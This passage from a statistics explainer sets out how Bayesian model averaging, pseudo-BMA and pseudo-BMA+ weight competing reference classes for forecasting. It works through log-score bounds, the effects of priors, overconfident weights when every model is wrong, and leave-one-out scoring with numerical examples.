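2. Taking logarithms, BMA's total log score ≥ best class's total log score − ln K.

If the starting weights are unequal, the best class's starting weight replaces 1/K in the bound, so BMA can score at most ln 100, or 4.6 points, below a best class that starts at 1%. Waxman and colleagues also give the exact gap, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the best class's final weight to its starting weight. For the 60 questions, that is ln(0.878/0.5) = 0.56. BMA would have totalled −37.70 if it had forecast them one by one, against −37.14 for A alone. The bound on this gap is 0.69.

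The proof does not require the classes to be statistical models. Zhdanov and Vovk note that the forecasts can come from experts who follow no fixed strategy. This suits reference classes, whose forecasts often rest partly on judgement. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) gives a similar bound for a family of loss functions, not only the log score, with ln K multiplied by a constant that depends on the function.

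For a long list of classes, the bound is useful only when there are many questions. With 1,000 classes, it limits the total loss to 6.9 points, or about 0.1 per question over 60 questions. Over only ten questions the bound is useless, because someone who answers 50% every time also loses just 6.9 points.

The bound also compares BMA only with the best single class. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) shows that with this kind of updating, BMA's total can never exceed the best class's. Yet a fixed mixture with equal weights would have scored −35.4 on the 60 questions, better than either class. BMA averages the probabilities the classes gave to the entire record, as if one class had produced all of it, whereas a fixed mixture averages their forecasts separately on each question.

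### Prior weights on the classes

The prior weights work like a head start in the scores. Someone who thought B three times as plausible as A would give B a head start of ln 3, or 1.1 points, which would lower the odds on A from 7.2 to 2.4 and its final weight from 88% to 71%. With a few dozen cases, a disagreement of that size still visibly changes the forecast.

Even equal weights depend on how the forecaster drew up the list of classes, since adding near-copies of a class raises their combined share. The effect is extreme when the forecaster mechanically lists every combination of features. With 67 possible features, only one combination uses none of them, while Steel counts about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ that use 33. Equal weights therefore put almost all the weight on classes with around 33 features. To avoid this, economists often treat the chance of including a feature as unknown and put a prior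 on it, which can spread the weight evenly over the possible numbers of features.

If no class is the true model, prior weights also need another meaning. Steel prefers to read them as beliefs about which models would be "useful proxies for" the process that generates the data. This makes it reasonable to start with more weight on a class that seems a closer analogy. But the updating still multiplies probabilities as though a single class had produced every outcome.

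### Priors inside a class

The prior on a class's own parameters can matter more, and its effect is easier to miss. Yao and colleagues give an example in which a model has one unknown number, with an estimate likely to lie between −1 and 1. The analyst chooses a vague prior, a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10. Although this prior is already almost flat over the range that matters, raising the standard deviation to 100 cuts the marginal likelihood about tenfold. The same total probability is spread over a range ten times as large, so the density near zero drops from about 0.04 to 0.004.

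If changing a model's prior divides its marginal likelihood by ten, even odds against a rival become odds of 1 to 10, and the model's weight falls from 50% to 9%. A weight that was small to begin with falls about tenfold. But the model's forecasts hardly change, because after a few observations the data determine the estimate under either prior. Steel notes that more data don't remove this tenfold penalty. The extra cases add nearly the same amount to the model's log score under both priors.

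Fong and Holmes show that changing the width of a prior can reverse a comparison between models. They generated 100 points from a straight line plus noise and compared a model with a slope, which was the correct one, to a model without. When the prior on the slope had a standard deviation of 1, the marginal likelihood of the correct model was 13 times that of the other. When the standard deviation was 100, the marginal likelihood of the model without a slope was 7 times that of the correct model.

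The sequential form of the marginal likelihood explains why. The first forecast relies entirely on the prior and the next few rely heavily on it, so a vague prior produces vague early forecasts that score poorly. Fong and Holmes suggest letting each model learn from some of the data, such as 10% or half, before scoring its forecasts. With this change, the model with a slope won under every prior they tried.

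For yes-or-no events the danger is usually smaller, because a flat prior on a rate can only spread between 0 and 1. The exception is a prior that adds almost nothing to the counts, such as Beta(0.01, 0.01). If a class with this prior has only one member, and the event happened in that case, the class gives the event a 99% probability in the next case. If the event then doesn't happen, the class loses 4.6 points on that one case. Classes that forecast durations, costs or dates face the full danger, because those quantities have no natural upper limit.

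### How small classes lose weight

The members a class had before scoring began serve as the training that Fong and Holmes recommend, so a small class starts with little training. Suppose the event happened in 20 of the 200 members of a large class and in 1 of the 10 members of a small one. The raw base rate is 10% in both, but with a flat prior the first forecast is 10.4% for the large class and 16.7% for the small one. If 2 of 20 scoring cases then have the event, and both classes' forecasts are updated after each case, the total log scores are −6.55 for the large class and −7.04 for the small one. From equal starting weights, the large class ends with 62% of the weight. The small class loses weight because its vaguer forecasts scored worse, not because it is small. If 4 of the 20 cases had had the event, its forecasts would have scored better than the large class's.

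The same mechanism penalises unnecessary splits, as AIC does. The 40 technology projects, of which 12 failed, can be modelled with one shared failure rate or with separate rates for public and private projects, using a flat prior for every rate. With 7 public and 5 private failures, BMA puts 70% of the weight on the shared rate. With 10 public and 2 private, it puts 94% on the split. Each extra rate starts at 50% and must be estimated from the data, so a split gets more weight only if the groups differ enough to make up for its poor early predictions.

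This penalty can remain after a class's forecasts improve, because the weights depend on its total score and not on how well it is forecasting now. Van Erven and colleagues demonstrated this on the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. One model predicted each character from the character before it, and the other used the two characters before it. The second had many more probabilities to learn, and it forecast worse for roughly the first 100,000 characters. It forecast better after that, but its total score was so far behind that BMA gave the simpler model more weight until about character 310,000. They propose putting the prior on sequences of models instead, which lets the forecaster start with the simple model and switch once the detailed one has learned enough. A narrow reference class whose record grows slowly has the same problem as the second model, and few forecasters will have enough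 cases for its total score to catch up.

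## Why Bayesian model averaging goes wrong when no class is the true model

Bayesian model averaging spreads weight over several classes only while it is unclear from the record which one is true. As cases accumulate, one class ends up with nearly all the weight, which is what we want if that class is the true model. If no class is true, the forecaster loses the benefit of blending them, and the forecasts can get worse as the record grows.

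*Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002) describes BMA as "soft model selection". Minka was replying to Domingos, who had compared several ways of combining models on benchmark datasets and was surprised that BMA did worst. Minka found this unsurprising, because combining models works by adding blends of the original models as new hypotheses, while BMA only hedges between the original models until the data favour one of them.

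### How one class gets all the weight

The argument has four steps:

1. A BMA weight is the probability that a class is the true one, assuming that exactly one of them is. This rules out the possibility that A is better on some questions and B on others, or that the truth lies between them.
2. If A and B start with equal weights, the log odds on A equal its total lead in log score. With a steady average lead per case, they grow in proportion to the number of cases.
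3. Over many cases, the average lead approaches the difference between the two classes' Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences from the truth. The class with the smaller divergence therefore ends up with all the weight.
4. A blend of the classes may have a smaller divergence than any of them. BMA ignores this, because its weights depend only on how well each class forecast separately.

A class's KL divergence is the average log score that a forecaster loses by using the class's forecasts instead of the true probabilities. For an event with true probability p and a forecast of q, it is

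p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

In the 60-question example, the event happened in 20% of the first group and 40% of the second. If those are the true rates, class A, which forecasts 10% and 50%, has an average divergence of 0.032 per question, and class B, which forecasts 30% and 20%, has an average of 0.065. A therefore gains an average of 0.033 points on B per question. An equal mixture of the two has a divergence of only 0.003, about a twelfth of A's, but BMA moves away from that mixture.

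Statisticians have known the third step since the 1960s, when Berk studied Bayesian inference under a wrong model. *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection* (2022) describes the closest model as "the best approximate answer", which is true if the answer has to be a single model.

The same thing happens to the unknown rate inside a class model. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that a wrong model's estimates settle on the parameter value with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. The range of uncertainty around that value shrinks as data arrive, but it doesn't reliably show how much the estimate would vary between samples. More data won't fix a wrong model, although they generally fix a badly chosen prior on a parameter.

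### More questions, worse forecasts

We can see this by changing the number of questions in the example while keeping the proportions the same. With 10 questions, for instance, the event happens in one of the five questions in the first group and two of the five in the second. The last column gives the average log score the resulting forecasts would get on new questions, half from each group.

| Questions so far | A's lead in log score | Weight on A | Forecast, group 1 | Forecast, group 2 | Average score on new questions |
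|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 20% | 35% | −0.589 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 18% | 37% | −0.588 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 15% | 42% | −0.591 |
| 60 | 1.98 | 0.88 | 12% | 46% | −0.602 |
| 600 | 19.75 | 1.00 | 10% | 50% | −0.619 |
| True rates | | | 20% | 40% | −0.587 |

The first ten questions improve the forecasts slightly, because they happen to bring the weight on A close to the best value, about 60%, which stacking would choose at every sample size in the table. After that, more questions make the forecasts worse. By 30 questions they are slightly worse than before the forecaster had seen any, and by 600 they are the same as A's. In the first group, BMA starts with exactly the right forecast and ends up forecasting half the true rate.

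The BMA weights are correct as a measure of which class is closer to the truth. A is closer than B, and 600 questions are strong evidence of that, but they aren't evidence that A should make all the forecasts.

*Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) includes a similar demonstration with a coin. The only candidate biases are 0.3 and 0.6, and the true bias is neither. The averaged forecast is close to the true bias after a few tosses, but then drifts towards 0.6, the candidate closer to the true bias. The same thing happens when the candidates are sine curves and straight lines and the true curve is not among them.

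### Two classes that are equally wrong

Even when two classes are equally far from the truth, so that neither has an average lead, their weights don't stay near 50%.

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, work through an example with a fair coin. One model gives heads a probability of 40% and the other gives it 60%. In our terms, these are two classes that forecast an event which really happens half the time. Each event multiplies the odds on the 60% class by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each non-event divides them by 1.5. The log odds therefore move up or down by ln 1.5, or 0.405, with equal probability. After n cases with x events, they are

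log odds on the 60% class = 0.405 × (2x − n)

The log odds between the classes follow a random walk. Their average stays at zero, but their typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of cases. After 1,000 cases, their standard deviation is 0.405 × √1,000, or 12.8. A class needs log odds of only ln 99, or 4.6, to hold 99% of the weight.

A small chance imbalance between events and non-events can give one class almost all the weight. If 506 of the 1,000 cases are events, there are 12 more events than non-events, and the odds in favour of the 60% class are 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1. If 494 are events, the odds are the same in favour of the 40% class. Both classes keep more than 1% of the weight only if the number of events is from 495 to 505, which has a 27% chance. So there is about a 73% chance that one class holds more than 99% of the weight, and which class it is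 depends on luck. The chance of such a lopsided result rises to 91% after 10,000 cases and 99% after a million.

As cases accumulate, the weights become more extreme even as the two classes' average scores become harder to tell apart. After 1,000 cases, a typical lead is 12.8 points, or 0.013 per case. After a million, it is about 405 points, but only 0.0004 per case. BMA's weights depend on the total lead, so they can look decisive when the average scores barely differ.

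Exact ties are rare, but Yang and Zhu find nearly the same problem when one model is slightly better. They replace the 40% model with a 42% model, which is closer to the truth than the 60% model and eventually gets all the weight. But after 1,000 tosses, the 60% model still has more than 99% of the weight in 14.8% of datasets. The chance of this stays above 1% for every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611.

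Suppose instead that one of two classes is true and they start with equal weights. After any given number of cases, the chance that the false class holds more than 99% of the weight is at most about 1%. For it to hold that much, the probability it assigned to the record must be more than 99 times the probability the true class assigned. The average of this ratio over all the records the true class could produce is at most 1, so the chance that it exceeds 99 is at most 1 in 99. This bound applies only if the true class is on the list.

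The problem also depends on how much the classes disagree. Yang and Zhu find that when the two models are at 40% and 42%, the better one wins without any such mistakes. Its average lead is 0.007 points per toss, the same as against a 60% model, because 40% and 60% are equally wrong. But a single toss moves the log odds by only about 0.04 when the rival is the 40% model, compared with about 0.36 when it is the 60% model. Larger steps make it easier for luck to outweigh the small average lead.

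Our classes A and B disagree widely too. The table above kept the proportions fixed, but in a real record they would vary. B's divergence is twice A's, but by a normal approximation B would still be ahead after 60 questions about a third of the time. After 600 questions, B would be ahead about 9% of the time and would have more than 99% of the weight about 5% of the time.

### The star-tree paradox

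Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why biologists often get suspiciously high probabilities for evolutionary family trees. Biologists compare DNA from several species and compute the probability of each possible tree, treating the trees as models. In the first such calculation, for five species of great apes, the most probable tree was plausible, but its probability was 0.9999 from only 739 sites in the DNA, which Yang and Zhu call "uncomfortably high". Such probabilities are now so common that biologists usually print them only where they are below 100%. Some must be wrong, because different models of evolution, or different samples of species, can lead to conflicting trees that each get very high probabilities.

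The problem is clearest when none of the candidate models is true. Three species have three possible trees, depending on which two are the closest relatives. If all three lineages split at the same moment, none of these trees is right, and the true history is a star with three equal branches. Data simulated from a star don't favour any of the three trees, so most biologists would want each to get a probability of one-third. In 2005, two groups of researchers reported that Bayesian analysis sometimes gives one tree a probability close to one instead.

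Kolaczkowski and Thornton argued in 2006 that the problem would disappear with enough data. They had used idealised data in which every DNA pattern appeared exactly as often as expected, and all three trees got equal support. This is like testing the two coin models on exactly 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. Steel and Matsen (2007), in *The Bayesian 'star paradox' persists for long finite sequences*, proved that with real sequences, the chance that a given tree's probability exceeds a threshold such as 99% does not fall to zero as the sequences get longer. (This is Mike Steel, not the Mark Steel who reviewed model averaging in economics.) Their result holds for any threshold and any smooth prior on the branch lengths that excludes no possible value.

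In that version of the puzzle, the three trees are not really wrong, because each becomes the star when its inner branch shrinks to zero. Yang and Zhu show that the paradox gets worse when the model of evolution is also wrong, as it nearly always is. They simulated four species whose DNA sites changed at different rates, then analysed the data with a model that assumes a single rate. The best-fitting version of each tree then kept an inner branch, so the trees remained distinct. As the sequences got longer, the probability of one tree rose to nearly 100% and the probabilities of the others fell to almost zero, with each tree equally likely to be the one favoured.

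Another simulation used data from a tree with a very short inner branch, so one tree was correct but the model of evolution was still wrong. A wrong tree got a posterior probability above 99% in 3.8% of datasets with 1,000 sites and in 16.6% with 10,000 sites. With enough data, the correct tree would get nearly all the probability, but over this range more data made confident mistakes more common.

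The extreme probabilities in real studies may instead arise because neighbouring DNA sites depend on each other, so that treating them as independent exaggerates the evidence. Yang and Zhu reply that extreme probabilities should then be more common in protein-coding genes, where sites interact more, but they are more common in noncoding DNA. That counts against dependence as the main cause, although it could still contribute.

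Their general result applies to any two models that are equally close to the truth and have the same number of unknown parameters. The behavior of the weights depends on whether the models' forecasts still differ once each model's parameters have reached their best-fitting values.

| Relationship between the models | Weight on one of them in very large datasets | Yang and Zhu's label |
|---|---|---|
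| Identical, or overlapping around the best fit | Settles at a sensible value, such as one-half | Good |
| Separate, but with the same forecasts at their best fit | Keeps varying from one dataset to another | Bad |
| Equally wrong, with different forecasts at their best fit | Near 0 in half of datasets and near 1 in the other half | Ugly |

In one example of the "bad" behaviour, two models describe a weighing balance that is in fact fair. One assumes that it reads too low by an unknown amount, and the other that it reads too high. Both models' estimates of the error end up close to zero, so their forecasts become the same. The weight on either model can end up anywhere between 0 and 1, but this hardly matters to a forecaster, because blending the forecasts gives the same result whatever the weight.

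Most disagreements between reference classes are closer to the "ugly" case. If large public projects fail half the time and software projects fail a fifth of the time, more precise estimates of those rates will still give different forecasts for a new government computer system.

### Overconfident weights in economics and neuroscience

These examples use artificial data, where the truth is known. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, looked for the same behaviour in two well-known applications. They resampled each study's data many times and recalculated the model probabilities to see whether the model with the highest probability in the published study still ranked first.

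The first application was the Smets–Wouters model of seven economic time series, the standard starting point for the models central banks use for forecasting and policy analysis. Smets and Wouters had compared the base version with eight variants, each with certain parameters fixed at known values. One variant got a probability of 0.99 and the base model got 0.01.

Oelrich and colleagues created 1,000 artificial datasets by resampling the original in blocks to preserve the links between neighbouring periods. In 35% of them, some model got a probability above 0.99, but the winners included five different models. So a slightly different sample of the same economy could easily have given another model an equally high probability. Smets and Wouters kept using the base model for the rest of their article, so they apparently weren't convinced by the 0.99 either.

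The second application used brain scans of people listening to speech. The original researchers wanted to know which of three brain regions receives the sound first, and allowed for more than one. One region alone got a probability of 1.00, to two decimal places, and this didn't change when Oelrich and colleagues removed a duplicated subject, leaving 25. They then resampled the subjects 10,000 times. Most of the resulting datasets strongly favoured the original region, but a noticeable share strongly favoured a different one, and few gave weak or inconclusive evidence.

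Resampling adds some noise, so these results are only a rough guide to what new data would show. They also can't prove that the lack of a true model is the cause. But if the published probabilities were trustworthy, resampling should rarely make a different model nearly certain, and in both applications it did so fairly often.

To find the cause, Oelrich and colleagues derived the variance of the log odds between two regression models across repeated samples. For models that assume the same amount of noise, it increases with three things:

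- how far apart the two models' best predictions are
- how much flexibility each model has that the other lacks
- how much the models underestimate the noise in the data.

The variance doesn't depend directly on how wrong the models are, although very wrong models have more room to differ from each other.

This is a problem for weighting reference classes, because forecasters deliberately consult very different classes, and the log odds between such classes vary the most. Oelrich and colleagues similarly argue that the advice to "stake out the corners in the model space" works if one can fill the space between the corners with many intermediate models, but that a short list of widely separated models is likely to produce overconfident weights.

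Treating related cases as independent has a similar effect to underestimating noise. Suppose each of our 60 questions had a near-duplicate that resolved the same way. Counting the duplicates as independent would raise the odds on A from 7.2:1 to about 52:1, and its weight from 88% to 98%, though the forecaster would have learned almost nothing new.

### Making the weights less extreme

A simple adjustment is to count each case as less than one. Jewson reviews methods that raise the probability of the data to a power below one, known as the learning rate. For class weights, this means multiplying every log score by the same fraction. With a learning rate of 0.1, the 600 questions would give A 88% of the weight instead of nearly 100%. A fixed fraction only delays the problem, since 6,000 questions would again give A nearly all the weight.

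*Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (2020) proposes averaging the model probabilities over many resampled datasets. When all the models are wrong, this gives more stable results and more reliably puts weight on the best models. If one of the models is true, though, the probabilities are slightly too cautious. Neither adjustment makes the weights depend on how well a blend forecasts, so neither is designed to find the 60% that would be best in our example.

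### The defence of BMA

Andrew Gelman, one of Yao's co-authors, writes in the blog post *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions (with Discussion)* that traditional BMA "doesn't work". The post also quotes a reply by the statisticians McAlinn, Aastveit and West, who say "This is not a failure of Bayesian thinking". They think the rules of probability are fine, and the mistake is to apply them blindly when their assumptions don't hold.

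Yang and Zhu consider a similar reply, that the extreme probabilities result from "user error", because the user left out the true model. Adding a 50% model would indeed solve the fair-coin problem, but they answer that a method shouldn't be so sensitive to the list of models, since even the elaborate models biologists have developed over decades are still wrong. They do recommend checking whether each model fits the data at all, which BMA's weights don't show. In the coin example, 506 heads in 1,000 tosses give the 60% model more than 99% of the weight, although that count is about six standard deviations below what the model predicts.

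A forecaster who can't write down the true model can still add blends of the listed models to the list. *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*, by Monteith, Carroll and colleagues, develops this approach. In the 60-question example, suppose we give equal starting weights to A, B and their equal mixture. After 60 questions, BMA gives the mixture 84% of the weight, A 14% and B 2%. The forecasts are 19% and 37%, much closer to the true rates than 12% and 46%. With more questions, BMA still moves all the weight to a single item, but that item is now the mixture, which is better than A or B. The forecasts then settle at 20% and 35%.

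Even without this change, BMA nearly matches the best single class, since its total log score can't fall more than ln K below that class's. This limits the harm when chance decides which class gets the weight. The 40% and 60% classes are equally wrong, so the expected score is the same whichever one gets it. The forecaster loses by not using the 50% forecast that an equal mixture would have given, which would have scored 0.02 points better per case, or about 20 points over the next 1,000.

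Some statisticians go further and argue that BMA is useful precisely because all the models are wrong. Steel's review quotes Edward George, who wrote in 1999 that BMA then improves on choosing one model because a mixture can approximate processes that no model on the list can. Steel also cites a study of economic growth in which BMA predicted substantially better by log score than the single most probable model. The dataset Steel describes from that line of work has 72 countries and 41 possible explanatory variables, which allow about two trillion combinations. With so many models and so few countries, any one model is unlikely to receive most of the weight.

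George's argument holds only while the weights remain spread out. Yao and colleagues tested this with simulated data that depended on 15 variables, using 15 models that each included only one of them. BMA predicted better than any method of picking a single model, but its advantage disappeared as the sample grew because BMA was then also picking a single model. Steel's defence and Yao's criticism are therefore compatible, since BMA is usually better than choosing one class and a good blend can be better than BMA.

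### When BMA is good enough

BMA can do nearly as well as the best blend in a few situations, such as when one class is already close to the truth. *CBMA* (2025), which uses BMA to construct ranges for new outcomes, makes this point about large lists of models. If the list contains a model with a very small KL divergence from the truth, giving that model all the weight barely worsens the forecasts. A forecaster can look for such a class by comparing its forecasts with how often the event happened in each group of questions.

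BMA also works well when all the classes err in the same direction. If the true rate is 10% and two classes forecast 20% and 30%, every blend is worse than the 20% class alone, so that class should get all the weight.

The weights also matter little if the classes give similar forecasts for the target, even if they disagreed about past cases. If two classes forecast 20% and 22% for the new project, the average will be between 20% and 22% whatever the weights.

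BMA is riskiest when the classes err in opposite directions, or when each does better on a different kind of question, as A and B do. A forecaster with a long record can spot this by comparing the score of an equal mixture with that of the best class. In the 60-question example, the equal mixture that BMA started with has outscored A, the class that BMA is shifting weight towards.

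## How pseudo-BMA weights classes by leave-one-out prediction

Pseudo-BMA keeps the form of Bayesian model averaging (BMA) but scores each class differently. BMA scores a class on forecasts made one after another, the first from its prior alone. Pseudo-BMA scores it on forecasts of each case made from all the others. This removes most of the effect of a vague prior, but one class can still end up with nearly all the weight. A refinement called pseudo-BMA+ makes this happen more slowly.

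### Leave-one-out prediction

To compute a leave-one-out score, we remove one case, fit the model to the rest, and take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the missing outcome. We then put the case back, repeat this for every other case, and add up the results:

leave-one-out score of class k = Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, k)

Here y₋ᵢ stands for all the outcomes except the i-th.

Suppose a class model has a flat prior and three cases, one event and two non-events. Without the event, the record is 0 events in 2 cases, and the forecast probability of an event is 1/4. Without one of the non-events, the record is 1 in 2, and the forecast probability of a non-event is 1/2. The leave-one-out score is ln(1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2), or −2.77. Fitting and scoring the model on all three cases would give −1.94. That score is higher because each case being forecast was also used to fit the model, and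 the gap tends to be larger for models that estimate more parameters from the data.

The method assumes that removing a case hides its outcome. If two questions depend on the same election, the one left in reveals the other's answer, so we should remove both together. In a reply to discussants of their article, Yao and colleagues recommend matching what is left out to the forecasting task, which could mean leaving out a single case, a whole group, or everything later than the case.

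### Leaving cases out without refitting

For a class that is just a count, leaving out a case takes one subtraction. Statisticians usually fit more elaborate models, such as a regression on several features of a project, by simulation. This produces a few thousand plausible sets of parameter values, called draws. Refitting such a model once for each of 300 cases takes about 300 times as long as fitting it once. Pareto-smoothed importance sampling (PSIS) avoids most of this work:

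1. Fit the model once, to all the cases.
2. To leave out case i, weight each draw by one over the probability it gives to that case's outcome. The original fit favoured draws that made the outcome likely, and the division cancels this.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for the upper tail of a set of numbers, to the largest weights. Replace them with smoothed values from the curve. With 4,000 draws, this affects the largest 189 weights.
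4. Average the draws' probabilities for the outcome of case i, using the new weights.

Without the smoothing, a few draws with very large weights can dominate the average. The fitted curve's estimated shape parameter, k-hat, also serves as a warning because it is higher when the tail is heavier. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, find the results reliable when k-hat is below 0.7, provided there are more than about 2,000 draws. For a smaller number of draws, S, the limit is 1 − 1/log₁₀ S, which is 0.67 for 1,000 draws.

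The limit reflects how slowly the error shrinks as the number of draws, S, increases. For unsmoothed weights with a true shape k between 0.5 and 1, the error is roughly proportional to S^(k−1). Halving it takes about 10 times as many draws when k is 0.7, and about 1,000 times as many when k is 0.9.

A high k-hat means that removing one case changes the fitted model a lot. For rare events, that case is likely to be the only event on record. If the draws are rates from a beta posterior, k for leaving out an event is one over the posterior's first parameter. A class with a single event therefore has a k of 0.5 under a flat prior, 0.67 under the Jeffreys prior, and 0.91 under Beta(0.1, 9.9). A model this simple doesn't need PSIS, but a larger model can have the same problem when its data include only one event.

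When k-hat exceeds 0.7, *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015) suggests refitting the model without the problem case, leaving out cases in larger batches, or using a model less sensitive to single observations. Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, ran each method 100 times on up to 37 combinations of models and datasets. They conclude that the PSIS total can be trusted only if every case's k-hat is below 0.7. Refitting for every case can also go wrong. On two datasets with observations that were very improbable under the model, it gave totals 17 and 78 points too low. An error of one point in a class's total changes its odds by a factor of 2.7, so errors this large would make the weights meaningless.

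### The formula and where it came from

Pseudo-BMA turns these totals into weights just as BMA does with its own:

weight on class k = exp(leave-one-out score of k) / Σⱼ exp(leave-one-out score of j)

Yao and colleagues trace the formula to two sources in the late 1970s. In 1978, Akaike proposed weighting models by exp(−AIC/2). Akaike's scale multiplies the penalised log score by −2, so this is the exponential of a model's log score minus one point per estimated number. Stone had shown in 1977 that AIC and leave-one-out scores agree in large samples for models fitted by maximum likelihood. They are already close for the 40 technology projects, even with a flat prior in the leave-one-out column:

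| Model of the 40 projects | Log score on the data it was fitted to | Minus one point per rate | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared rate, 12 failures | −24.43 | −25.43 | −25.42 |
| Separate rates, 7 public and 5 private failures | −24.20 | −26.20 | −26.15 |
| Separate rates, 10 public and 2 private failures | −20.36 | −22.36 | −22.32 |

With 10 public and 2 private failures, pseudo-BMA puts 96% of the weight on separate rates, and BMA puts 94% there.

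The other source is a 1979 article by Geisser and Eddy. A Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods. Geisser and Eddy replaced each marginal likelihood with the product of the model's leave-one-out probabilities and called the result a pseudo-Bayes factor. These products are not probabilities of the whole record. For example, with three cases and a flat prior, the products for the eight possible sequences add up to 1.22 instead of 1. BMA's guarantee of finishing within ln K points of the best class therefore doesn't extend to pseudo-BMA when the models learn from the scoring cases.

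In *Stacking, pseudo-BMA, and AIC type weights for combining Bayesian predictive distributions*, Vehtari explains how the method got its current name. Users of Stan, a program for fitting Bayesian models, kept asking how to combine their models, and some were already exponentiating leave-one-out scores. Vehtari and co-authors doubted this was a good idea, studied it, and named it after Geisser and Eddy's factor.

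### What leave-one-out scoring repairs

Under BMA, a vague prior lowers a class's weight by making its early forecasts worse. Leave-one-out scoring involves no early forecasts, because it predicts each case from the other n − 1. In the earlier example, widening a prior's standard deviation from 10 to 100 cut a model's odds about tenfold under BMA. If that model has ten observations with a noise standard deviation of 1, the same widening changes its leave-one-out score by less than 0.01.

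This works only if the other cases outweigh the prior. A class with one event and one non-event scores −2.2 under a flat prior and −9.2 under Beta(0.01, 0.01), because the forecast for each case draws on only one other case. The method also doesn't necessarily help small classes. In the earlier example of two classes with 200 and 10 members and 20 scoring cases, BMA gave the large class 62% of the weight, and pseudo-BMA gives it 64%. The flat prior still pulls the small class's forecasts noticeably towards 50%, even though each forecast draws on 29 cases.

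Many forecasters will get no benefit from leave-one-out prediction. If each class supplies a fixed base rate, calculated from its own members before scoring starts, removing a scoring case doesn't change the probability the class gives to that case's outcome. On the 60 questions, pseudo-BMA therefore gives class A the same 88% weight as BMA with equal starting weights.

Pseudo-BMA's weights concentrate on one class, as BMA's do, because both depend exponentially on a total score. This happens whether or not each class's predictions are updated using the cases.

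### Pseudo-BMA+

A's lead of 1.98 points is small compared with its uncertainty. The difference between the two classes' scores has a standard deviation of 0.62 across the 60 questions, so the total difference has a standard error of 0.62 × √60, or about 4.8. B could easily have led on another 60 questions of the same kind. Pseudo-BMA ignores this uncertainty, and Yao and colleagues proposed pseudo-BMA+ to account for it.

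The method uses the Bayesian bootstrap, which Rubin introduced in 1981. An ordinary bootstrap builds new datasets by drawing cases at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. The Bayesian version keeps every case but varies how much each one counts:

1. Compute every class's leave-one-out log score on every case.
2. Draw a random positive number for each case from an exponential distribution, then rescale the numbers so that they average 1.
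3. Multiply each case's scores by its number, using the same numbers for all classes, and add up each class's total.
4. Turn the totals into weights with the pseudo-BMA formula.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and average the weights. The default in Stan's *loo model weights* is 1,000 repetitions.

For the 60 questions, this lowers A's weight from 88% to about 65%. In about two-thirds of the repetitions, one class gets more than 90% of the weight. The average is still moderate because that class is A in 48% of repetitions and B in 19%.

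Yao and colleagues also mention a quicker adjustment, which subtracts half of each class's standard error from its total. Here it lowers A's weight only to 84%, because the two classes have similar standard errors.

In their published article, Yao and colleagues say that pseudo-BMA+ gives the same weights as BMA when the models have nothing to estimate. That is true of plain pseudo-BMA but not of pseudo-BMA+ as their own formula defines it. The random reweighting in pseudo-BMA+ changes the totals even when every forecast is fixed, as the drop from 88% to 65% shows.

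The adjustment has a similar effect on fitted models. In an example from Stan's documentation, four regressions predict the energy content of milk in 17 primate species. Pseudo-BMA gives the best model 96% of the weight, and pseudo-BMA+ gives it 86%. Weights based on exponentiated scores can still be distorted by near-copies. In the same example, under a closely related weighting method, the best model's share falls from 96% to 85% when the list contains ten copies of one of the weaker models.

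Even 65% may be too high. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, show that the usual standard error and the Bayesian bootstrap can both mislead when there are few cases, when the models predict similarly, or when the data contain outliers that the models don't fit. Stan's *loo glossary* warns about comparisons with fewer than 100 cases or a lead below 4 points, and our example meets both conditions. For small samples, it suggests doubling the standard error as a rough correction. Doubling the spread of A's lead would lower A's weight to about 58%. Leave-one-out scores normally also depend on each other because the fitted models share most of their data, but that problem doesn't arise here because our forecasts are fixed, not fitted.

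### Pseudo-BMA+ with more questions

Pseudo-BMA+ helps most when two classes are equally wrong. In Yang and Zhu's fair-coin example, 506 heads in 1,000 tosses gave the 60% model more than 99% of the weight under BMA. Pseudo-BMA+ would give it about 65%. The chance that either model gets more than 99% after 1,000 tosses falls from about 73% under BMA to about 2% under pseudo-BMA+. The weights still depend on luck, since any value between 0 and 1 is about as likely as any other, but they are rarely extreme.

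If class A is even slightly better, its weight still approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. With many questions, A's weight is close to the share of repetitions in which A leads, and that share depends on A's lead divided by the lead's standard error. The lead grows in proportion to the number of questions, but its standard error grows only in proportion to the square root of that number, so the ratio keeps rising. It is about 0.4 after 60 questions and 1.3 after 600.

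The table holds fixed the event proportions from the 60-question example. The pseudo-BMA+ weights are normal approximations with a small correction for skewness. The reweighted leads are nearly symmetric, so a simulation should give almost the same figures.

| Questions | Weight on A, BMA and pseudo-BMA | Weight on A, pseudo-BMA+ | Pseudo-BMA+ forecast, group 1 | Pseudo-BMA+ forecast, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
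| 10 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 19% | 37% |
| 30 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 18% | 38% |
| 60 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 17% | 40% |
| 600 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 12% | 47% |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 10% | 50% |
| True rates | | | 20% | 40% |

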